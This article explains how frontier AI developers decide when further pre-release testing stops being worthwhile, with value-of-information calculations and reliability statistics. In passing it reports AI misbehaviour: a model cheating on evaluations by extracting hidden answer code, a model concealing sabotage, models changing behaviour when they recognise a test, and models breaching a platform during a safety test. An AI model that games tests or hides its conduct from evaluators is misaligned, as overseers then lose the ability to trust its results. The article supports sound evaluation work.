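# When to stop testing a frontier AI model before release and rely on safeguards instead

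## What is a frontier model tested for before release, and what does testing cost?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system whose abilities match or exceed those of the best earlier systems. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one before release to learn whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and whether it might work against the people in charge of it. They also use safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, monitoring of its use, and security against theft. More testing usually teaches a developer something, but at some point the results no longer change what the developer should do, and the time and money would do more good if spent on safeguards. Judging when that happens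 requires knowing what the tests are for and how much time and money they take.

The frontier moves with each release, so no fixed list of abilities defines it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests systems that are likely to match or surpass the state of the art. It says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the amount of computing used in training can be a rough guide, though this could miss other risky systems. Some developers also set a minimum amount of training computation, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Models below the minimum skip the dangerous-capability tests unless they are specialised in a worrying way, such as being trained mainly on biological sequences.

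### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to test what a model can do. The cheapest is to compare a new model's scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 drew a conclusion of this kind in May 2026, reporting that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A more direct method is to check whether the model can supply the skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as a laboratory technique that novices lack. The most realistic method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates.

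A low score on any of these tests may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the most the model can do, an effort called elicitation. Testers may use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, or wrap the model in software that gives it tools and lets it retry. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that an experimental wrapper more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Because better elicitation could raise scores, OpenAI described its results for GPT-4.5 as probable lower bounds on what the model could do.

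Behaviour is tested separately from capability, because a model that can deceive its users may do so often or never. To measure this in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another AI model conduct about 2,400 simulated investigations and grade the transcripts for deception, sabotage and other faults. The company notes that this sample is tiny compared with real use and is certain to miss some very rare failures. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may also change its behaviour.

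Safeguard tests examine the product with its protections in place. OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5 on long questions about making biological weapons show how this differs from a capability test. Before the company added its protections, the model scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage of the process. Afterwards it scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer. This is weak evidence about the safeguards, since the test covered only plain requests. In a proper safeguard test, skilled people (a "red team") try to trick the model into answering or to get past the filters around it.

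### How results feed the release decision

Most large developers tie their tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or rule requires stronger protection. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company without human help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies' frameworks prescribe particular safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

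If one sets those differences aside, a developer with a finished model can do one of three things:

- **Release it with light safeguards**, meaning the refusal training and usage rules that any public model gets.
- **Release it with strong safeguards.** OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity.
- **Hold it back** until the safeguards improve. The rule in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, was that the company could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower.

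This is a simplification, because a developer can also release a model to a few trusted partners first or set low limits on use. Both options fall between the second action and the third.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses capability evaluations to assess whether safeguards are necessary and red teaming to assess whether they are sufficient. Each supports a different kind of safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. An "inability" case uses capability tests to argue that the model cannot cause the harm in question. A "red teamed" case is for a model that can cause the harm, and uses failed attacks to argue that bad actors will not gain access to that capability.

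Capability tests help a developer choose between light safeguards and something stronger, but they cannot show that a filter works. A test attack on the safeguards helps the developer choose between releasing the model with strong safeguards and holding it back. A developer already committed to strong safeguards therefore gains little for that release from another capability test, unless the test might reveal a danger that those safeguards were not built to contain.

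Real adversaries may put far more effort into attacking safeguards than a red team can. To compensate, Shah and colleagues would give the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or loosen the safeguards during the test. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. They acknowledge that current methods measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, and that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

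Behaviour tests fit the scheme less neatly. Evidence that a model deceives or sabotages could justify monitoring it more closely or holding it back, depending on how severe and frequent the behaviour is. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 showed more of some unwanted behaviours and was better at concealing sabotage, but judged none of this serious enough to affect the release. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and an internal review team criticised it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy then made the final decision on which level of protection the model required.

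### How long outside testers have had

Developers run most tests themselves, but they also invite outsiders, such as the AI Security Institute and METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether frontier systems could pose catastrophic risks. The time these outsiders get varies considerably.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days of access |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work |
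| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days of testing |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, as quoted by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. According to that card, METR had an earlier version of the model. The second figure comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, and the third from the Institute's own summary, which Anthropic printed in its card for Opus 4.6. The figures measure slightly different things, since a week of access need not mean a week of work.

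The testing windows do not show a steady decline either. miclchen, who compiled the list with an AI model and then spot-checked it, records a window of 8 days for one outside tester of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The list also leaves out every model with no published duration. The windows it records from early 2025 onwards run from three working days to about three weeks, while the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

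How long testing takes depends on the question it has to answer. The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work and attacks by experts take one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full expert red teaming and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. An alarming or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next.

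Three working days is therefore enough for the lightest tier of testing or for one narrow question. The Institute used its three days to test whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no instances, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of the same model twelve days before release and declined to draw any conclusions. The model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo expected that experiments able to get around this would take significant time.

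Longer testing windows would help with these problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that extra time lets testers design methods for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them. This should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

When testing happens matters as well as how long it lasts. After its work on GPT-5, METR pointed out that the risks it had examined also arise from use inside the company and from theft of the model. According to OpenAI's account, METR noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would have been before it received access. An extra week of testing just before release would not have solved this problem.

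### What testing costs

Testing takes computing, expert time and delay, and when models outgrow the old tests, somebody has to pay for harder ones.

Longer tasks need more computing. OpenAI tracks progress towards self-improving AI partly with a test made up of 75 data-science competitions, and a model gets 24 hours on each, or up to 100 hours in some experiments. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, testers said that larger security tests were becoming too expensive because of the computing they use. These testers often share one connection to the model with others, and its use is capped, so they run out of queries before they run out of time.

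The developer often covers part of this cost. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the nonprofit accepts no payment for its assessments, but that companies have provided access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because companies give this access voluntarily. He attributes the short windows and tight caps to that dependence.

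Developers can't easily reduce the expert time that testing takes, because the most informative tests need people with rare skills. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and devise three troubleshooting questions for each. Twelve other experts then took the test to provide a human baseline. Trials with volunteers take even more resources. The Frontier Model Forum calls them extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model.

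Longer testing windows mainly burden the developer, which must delay the release and have its staff support the outside testers. Charnock and colleagues list both as drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some companies avoid part of the delay by installing safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result and continuing the detailed tests during a limited release. Time pressure can also degrade the tests. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software evaluating that same model. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such an arrangement, but did not think a significant risk had arisen in this case.

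The last cost is replacing saturated evaluations, which can be expensive. An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer show they lack the ability being tested. Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of one standard set of hacking challenges when given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress.

Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular security test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, he said, and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of building the test. One AI company dismissed the difficulty, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That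 would avoid the purchase price but could harm outsiders. The week before, OpenAI's models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

### Precise measurements and settled decisions

Whether these costs are justified depends on whether the results settle the decision, which is different from how precise they are. Suppose a rule requires strong safeguards for any model that scores 100 or more on some scale. A test that places one model's score between 10 and 40 is imprecise but still shows that the rule doesn't apply. For another model, even a very precise estimate of 99 to 101 would not show whether the rule applies.

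METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of the first kind (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The last estimate is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

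METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion depends on the quality of that evidence and covers only one threshold. But a better estimate of the time horizon would have changed the conclusion only if it had also overturned the other evidence.

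The Frontier Model Forum makes a more general version of this argument. When a model is far below a threshold, even a large measurement error would not bring it close, but when it is near the threshold, a small gain on a test may matter a great deal.

Opus 4.6 was a case of the second kind. Its scores on short research tasks were clear, but they had reached about the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for automated research. Running the tasks again would have made the scores more precise, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model could do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, even with the better tools expected soon.

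A developer can also settle a release decision while still uncertain about the model's capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability anyway, mainly to prepare the organisation for stronger versions. OpenAI might have learned more about the model from another biology test, but the result would have changed the release only if it had been reassuring enough for the company to drop those safeguards, or bad enough to hold the model back.

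## How do you work out whether another test is worth running?

OpenAI protected GPT-5 as if it had crossed the biology threshold, so few test results could have changed the release. Value-of-information analysis quantifies that kind of reasoning. The value of information is how much a developer can expect its decision to improve from learning something first. If the money, staff time and delay a test requires outweigh that improvement, the developer should skip it.

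Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the method in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, for problems such as how many items a factory should inspect before it accepts a batch. The engineer Ronald Howard named it in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The method always starts from a particular decision. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) likewise advise people who build AI evaluations to specify which decision depends on an evaluation before building it.

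### The formulas

The analysis needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a loss for each action in each state. Without further information, the developer's best choice is the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its losses weighted by the probabilities. With perfect information, the developer would learn the true state first and then choose the best action for it. The difference between the two expected losses is the value of perfect information:

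Value of perfect information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a,s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ L(a,s)

L(a,s) is the loss from action *a* in state *s*, and p(s) is the probability of that state. The developer picks one action for all states in the first term and a separate action for each state in the second. No test can be worth more than the difference between the two terms, because a test can at most reveal the true state. If even the cheapest available test costs more than this difference, the developer can stop testing without working out how good the test is.

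A real test returns some result *r*, which shifts the probabilities without settling them. Its value is:

Value of a test = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a,s) − Σᵣ P(r) minₐ Σₛ p(s|r) L(a,s)

P(r) is the chance of getting result *r*, and p(s|r) is the probability of state *s* given that result, calculated using Bayes' rule.

By this formula, a test is worth zero if the same action would be best after every result it could return. The developer would take that action with or without the test, so the test doesn't change the developer's expected loss, however accurate or surprising the results are.

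Jean-Pierre Ponssard's 1974 paper, *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, defines an experiment as a set of probabilities that the decision-maker might end up with, each with its own chance of occurring. The test has value only if at least one of those probabilities would change the best action.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its finished model is dangerous, meaning it would give attackers real help. The developer can release the model with light safeguards, release it with strong safeguards, or hold it back. Harm to the public, the cost of safeguards and the benefits users miss are all counted as losses on a single scale.

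| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Strong safeguards | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Hold back | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With strong safeguards, the loss is 5 even if the model is safe, because filters cost money and block some legitimate users. If the model is dangerous, the loss is 15, because some harm still gets through. The expected loss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7, the lowest of the three actions. Holding back is never the best action here because strong safeguards have a lower loss whether the model is safe or dangerous, but that would change if the safeguards might fail.

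With perfect information, the developer would use light safeguards on a safe model and lose nothing, and strong safeguards on a dangerous one and lose 15. The expected loss would be 0.2 × 15 = 3, so perfect information is worth 7 − 3 = 4. All of this gain comes from the cases in which the model is safe and the developer can skip precautions it doesn't need. Learning the truth can't make the release any safer, because the developer already plans to use strong safeguards.

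The switching probability is the probability of danger at which the best action changes. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected loss is 100*p* with light safeguards and 5 + 10*p* with strong ones. These are equal when *p* = 5/90, so the switching probability is about 5.6%. A test can therefore change this decision only if a reassuring result would lower the probability of danger from 20% to below 5.6%.

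Now take a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 140 of the dangerous models and misses 60. It also flags 80 of the safe models and clears 720. A clean result could then have come from any of 780 models, of which 60 are dangerous. Bayes' rule is the same count written in probabilities:

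P(dangerous | clean) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%

The clean result cuts the probability of danger by more than half but leaves it above 5.6%, so strong safeguards remain the best choice. After an alarm, the probability is 140/220, or about 64%, and strong safeguards are again the best choice. The test is worth 0 because neither result changes the decision.

A test that catches 80% misses only 40 dangerous models, so the probability of danger after a clean result falls to 40/760, or 5.3%, just low enough for the developer to switch to light safeguards. Switching saves 5 units on each of the 720 safe models that pass, or 3,600 in total, but loses 85 units on each of the 40 dangerous models that pass, or 3,400 in total. The net gain is 200 units across the 1,000 models, or 0.2 per model. With a test that catches 95%, only 10 dangerous models pass, the loss falls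 to 850 units, and the net gain rises to 2.75 per model.

| Dangerous models caught | Chance of a clean result | Danger after a clean result | Danger after an alarm | Best action after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 7.7% | 64% | Strong safeguards | 0 |
| 80% | 76% | 5.3% | 67% | Light safeguards | 0.2 |
| 95% | 73% | 1.4% | 70% | Light safeguards | 2.75 |

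A test's value is zero until its detection rate reaches about 79% and then climbs quickly, so money spent on improving a mediocre test could be worth far more than the test itself. The test that catches 80% of dangerous models would be worth nothing if it also flagged more than 15% of safe ones, because the developer would then drop its strong safeguards too rarely to make up for the dangerous models that pass.

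*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches the same threshold using odds. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies the odds of danger by no more than τ = 1/(L × O₀), where L is the loss from wrongly trusting an unsafe model divided by the loss from needless caution, and O₀ is the odds of danger before the test. In the example, L is 85/5 = 17 and O₀ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so τ is about 0.235. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.33, which is too high to justify release, but if it catches 80%, the multiplier is 0.22, which is low enough.

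Kaur also shows why a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. If a red-team procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure against a new model is no evidence of safety. To estimate a procedure's detection rate, testers need to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report their detection rates. This is a serious gap because developers need the rate for the calculation above, and real tests may miss dangerous models for reasons such as weak elicitation or evaluation awareness.

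Her formula also indicates how much testing rare harms would need. Suppose a regulator treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a needless delay and wants to tell whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. If the regulator initially considers the two rates equally likely, it would need 915 trials without a harmful output to settle on the lower one. It would need 9,204 such trials for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

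### Plans with more than one test

A developer that values each test separately can stop too early. Suppose it runs the test that catches 70% of dangerous models twice, and the errors in the two runs are independent. Then 18 of the 200 dangerous models and 648 of the 800 safe models would pass both times. The probability of danger after two clean results is 18/666, or 2.7%, well below the switching probability. The two runs together are worth 1.71, although one run alone is worth nothing. The developer therefore has to apply the zero-value rule to every plan it could carry out, including plans that continue only if the early results are clean.

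This result depends largely on the two runs being independent. If the second run missed exactly the same 60 dangerous models as the first, it would add nothing. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Prompts written from a common template can also produce correlated results. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, a suite of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 150 independent ones.

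### The cost of delay

To decide whether to run a test, the developer subtracts its direct cost and the cost of any delay from its value. Suppose each week of delay costs 1 unit, which means that holding the model back for about seven months would cost the 30 units in the table. Even if the tests were free, the one that catches 95% of dangerous models would be worth running only if it delayed the release by less than 2.75 weeks. For the test that catches 80%, the limit would be about a day and a half. Even a perfect test could not justify a delay of more than four weeks.

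The only time that counts against a test is the time it adds to the schedule. A test may add none if it runs while engineers are still building the filters. A test that continues during a limited release also adds none, and the Frontier Model Forum says some companies already test this way.

Delay can also have benefits unrelated to test results. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It counts each year of waiting as a loss to the developer and adds the harm that accumulates before release. But waiting also gives selected defenders time to use the model before everyone else gets it. A developer that plans to give defenders this early access might rightly wait even when it has nothing left to learn from testing, and it should then justify the delay by what the defenders will do with the time.

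### Releases that cannot be undone

A company can tighten the safeguards after release if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of the model's weights once it publishes them. This gives waiting some extra value, because a developer that waits can still choose either option later.

We can extend the example to calculate the extra value of keeping the choice open. Suppose each loss is split evenly between the two halves of the model's life, and use during the first half reveals whether the model is dangerous. A developer that starts with strong safeguards can drop them at the halfway point if the model proves safe. It then loses 2.5 on a safe model instead of 5, and its overall expected loss falls from 7 to 5, so the extra value is 2 units.

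A developer that starts with light safeguards on its own servers can also correct its mistake. If the model is dangerous, the developer loses 50 in the first half and 7.5 in the second, a total of 57.5, compared with the full 100 if it publishes the weights. On the company's own servers, light safeguards are still the best choice when the probability of danger is below 5.6%. For published weights, the comparison is between 100p and 2.5 + 12.5p, and the switching probability falls to 2.9%. A clean result from the test that catches 80% of dangerous models would no longer be good enough, because it left a 5.3% probability of danger.

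Perfect information before release is now worth only 2 units instead of 4, because a developer that starts with strong safeguards will learn the truth halfway through anyway. A cautious release that the developer can adjust therefore partly replaces further testing.

That depends on use revealing the danger. Economists have disagreed about how fast society should adopt AI as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replied that if regulators learn about harms only through real use, faster adoption can be better because the harms come to light sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption. Gans's argument fits frequent, modest harms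 well, such as faulty advice or petty fraud, but fits a possible pandemic badly, since the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that when harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disasters makes people steadily more confident that the technology is safe. Yet a year without a disaster may be no better evidence of safety than a clean result from a test with a low detection rate.

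Competition can reduce the value of waiting, or make it seem lower than it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, finds that developers undervalue the option to wait because they fear coming second. It also finds that delay has no value as a hedge if catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first. That condition is strict, and it doesn't hold if the more careful developer's model would be less likely to cause the catastrophe than its rival's.

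### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that the developer made up the 0.2. Nobody has a record of thousands of similar models showing what share proved dangerous, and one expert could reasonably say 2% and another 40%.

The developer can do part of this calculation without estimating the probability, p, that the model is dangerous. Below the switching probability, it would choose light safeguards. Perfect information would save it 85 units if the model was dangerous, so that information is worth 85p. Above the switching probability, it would choose strong safeguards. Perfect information would save it 5 units if the model was safe, so that information is worth 5(1 − p). Perfect information is therefore worth 0.85 units at a probability of 1%, 4 at 20% and 2.5 at 50%. Its value peaks at about 4.7 units, at the switching probability, so a test that costs more than that is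 not worth running for this decision, whatever the probability.

More generally, call the loss from needless strong safeguards *a* and the extra loss from using light safeguards on a dangerous model *b*. Perfect information is worth at most ab/(a + b), whatever the probability of danger. This is always less than *a*, so when strong safeguards work, testing is never worth more than the loss from applying them needlessly. Increasing the loss from light safeguards on a dangerous model from 100 to 1,000 raises the limit only from 4.7 to just under 5. Increasing the loss from strong safeguards on a safe model from 5 to 20 raises it from 4.7 to about 16. A developer deciding how much to test should therefore find out how much money its safeguards cost and how many legitimate requests they refuse. It can measure both far more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

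But the limit still depends on the losses, which are also open to dispute. Capability tests can't supply them because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, such tests focus on what a model can do and don't directly measure the risk it poses. The losses have to come from other sources, such as studies of attackers, records of past incidents or expert judgement. The figure of 15 for strong safeguards on a dangerous model is especially important because it assumes that the safeguards contain most of the harm.

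The value of another test also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose that 10 of those 15 units, and all 100 of the units lost under light safeguards, are harm to outsiders, and that the company counts only a tenth of that harm. By its own count, the company would then lose 10 units on a dangerous model with light safeguards and 6 with strong ones. The switching probability would rise from 5.6% to 56%, so the company would release the model with light safeguards, and perfect information would be worth only 0.8 units to it. A regulator who counts all the harm could therefore disagree with the company about whether to test further, even if they agreed on every probability. Acemoglu and Lensman argue more generally that adoption is inefficient when firms do not bear all the damage they cause.

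The limit applies to a single release, too. A test built for one model may inform decisions about the next one, and a full account would include that value. This could justify an expensive test that the current release does not need, although the developer could also run it after release.

### Formal models of testing effort

Several researchers have built formal models of testing for AI systems. The models described below help with parts of the calculation of what another test would be worth for a release decision, but none covers the whole calculation.

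One of those parts is the chance that a set of tests misses a dangerous model. An early attempt to estimate it, *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), places dangers on a scale of severity and gives the tests a sensitivity at each level. The chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold falls exponentially as the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level rises. In one scenario, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With even testing along the scale, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 10%. If the testers run short of resources and sensitivity drops above level 6, the chance rises to 40%. In the release example above, that increase would make a useful set of tests worthless. Bova and colleagues deliberately left harms out of their analysis, so it can't be used to estimate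 how much harm the difference would cause.

The detection rate also depends on how the model responds to being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that a company will deploy only if it passes all of 1,000 tests. The paper assumes an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code once deployed. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved on 1% of all tasks, whether or not they were tests, a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always recognise a test, it would pass every one, and the company would learn nothing about its conduct in deployment, however many tests it ran. If it could not tell tests from real use, it would do best for itself by misbehaving about once in 1,000 tasks, which would give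 it a 37% chance of passing. These are toy models, and the paper leaves the cost of testing to future work.

Other research reduces the number of attempts a test needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise enough, for instance once the range of likely values is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial evaluations, each with about 2,000 planned attempts, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It requires more evidence before stopping when a model almost never succeeds, since a single success at a dangerous task may matter a great deal. However, the stopping rule depends only on how precise the score is, not on whether it settles the decision.

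*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a stopping rule for a whole release. A developer gives the system tasks like those it will be used for and records each new kind of failure. After every task, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure, and stops when that limit falls below a tolerance chosen in advance. Ordinary statistical limits become unreliable if the developer keeps checking them and stops at a convenient moment. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. The gambler loses money when a task reveals a new kind and gains a little when it doesn't, so large enough winnings are strong evidence that new kinds are rare enough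 to stop testing. On records of real coding sessions, with a tolerance of 10%, the method stopped after an average of 3,045 sessions.

The rule gives every failure the same weight, whether it is a deleted database or a trivial bug. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that if a vanishingly rare failure could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures. The developer also has to choose the tolerance, and one way to do so would be to compare losses, as in the calculation that produced the 5.6%.

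The two approaches also differ in close cases. Li and colleagues prove that when the true chance of a new failure is only just below the tolerance, any valid procedure may have to run for an extremely long time before it can stop. If the developer has set the tolerance at the point where releasing and holding back are equally good, a mistake that close to the tolerance does very little harm in either direction, so value-of-information analysis would let the developer stop much sooner.

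## Which uncertainties shrink with more testing, and which do not?

Testers try only a small share of the requests that users will make, so any result depends partly on luck. This sampling error shrinks as they run more trials. Results can also contain systematic error, which skews them in the same direction every time, for instance because the testers gave the model poor tools. Repeating the same test does not reduce it. The detection rates in the worked example combined both kinds of error, and a developer has to separate them when deciding whether to test further.

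### The rule of three

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and the model never fails. If its true chance of failing on each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

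p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials the bound is 0.03%, which is compatible with up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

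| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

If a model doesn't fail in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but n trials aren't enough to establish that. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7/n. In Kaur's example, 520 templated prompts carried about as much information as 150 independent ones, so the bound would be 2% instead of 0.6%.

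A safeguard can lower the number of failures much faster than testing can lower the bound on that number. Suppose the developer with 10,000 clean trials adds a filter that blocks 99% of the failures. The 300,000 possible failures fall to 3,000. Without the filter, the developer would need a million clean trials to support a bound that low. The developer has to test the filter too, but that takes far fewer trials. By the rule of three, if the filter blocks all of 300 harmful outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of similar outputs. That rate may not hold in real use, where harmful outputs may be unlike the 300 in the test.

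### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, calculated how long it would take to test a claim of this kind in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, engineers would have seen only one failure, which is too few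 for a reliable estimate.

Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, but this doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. If the trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

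Common faults show up early in testing and leave the rare ones behind. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust it. The same problem arises when an AI developer retrains a model to remove a bad behaviour, because the earlier tests were run on a slightly different model.

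Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer should expect after a period without failures. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no idea of its failure rate. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A model that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without one, and the same holds for any length of test. If we count uses instead of hours, a model that has passed 10,000 trials has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure.

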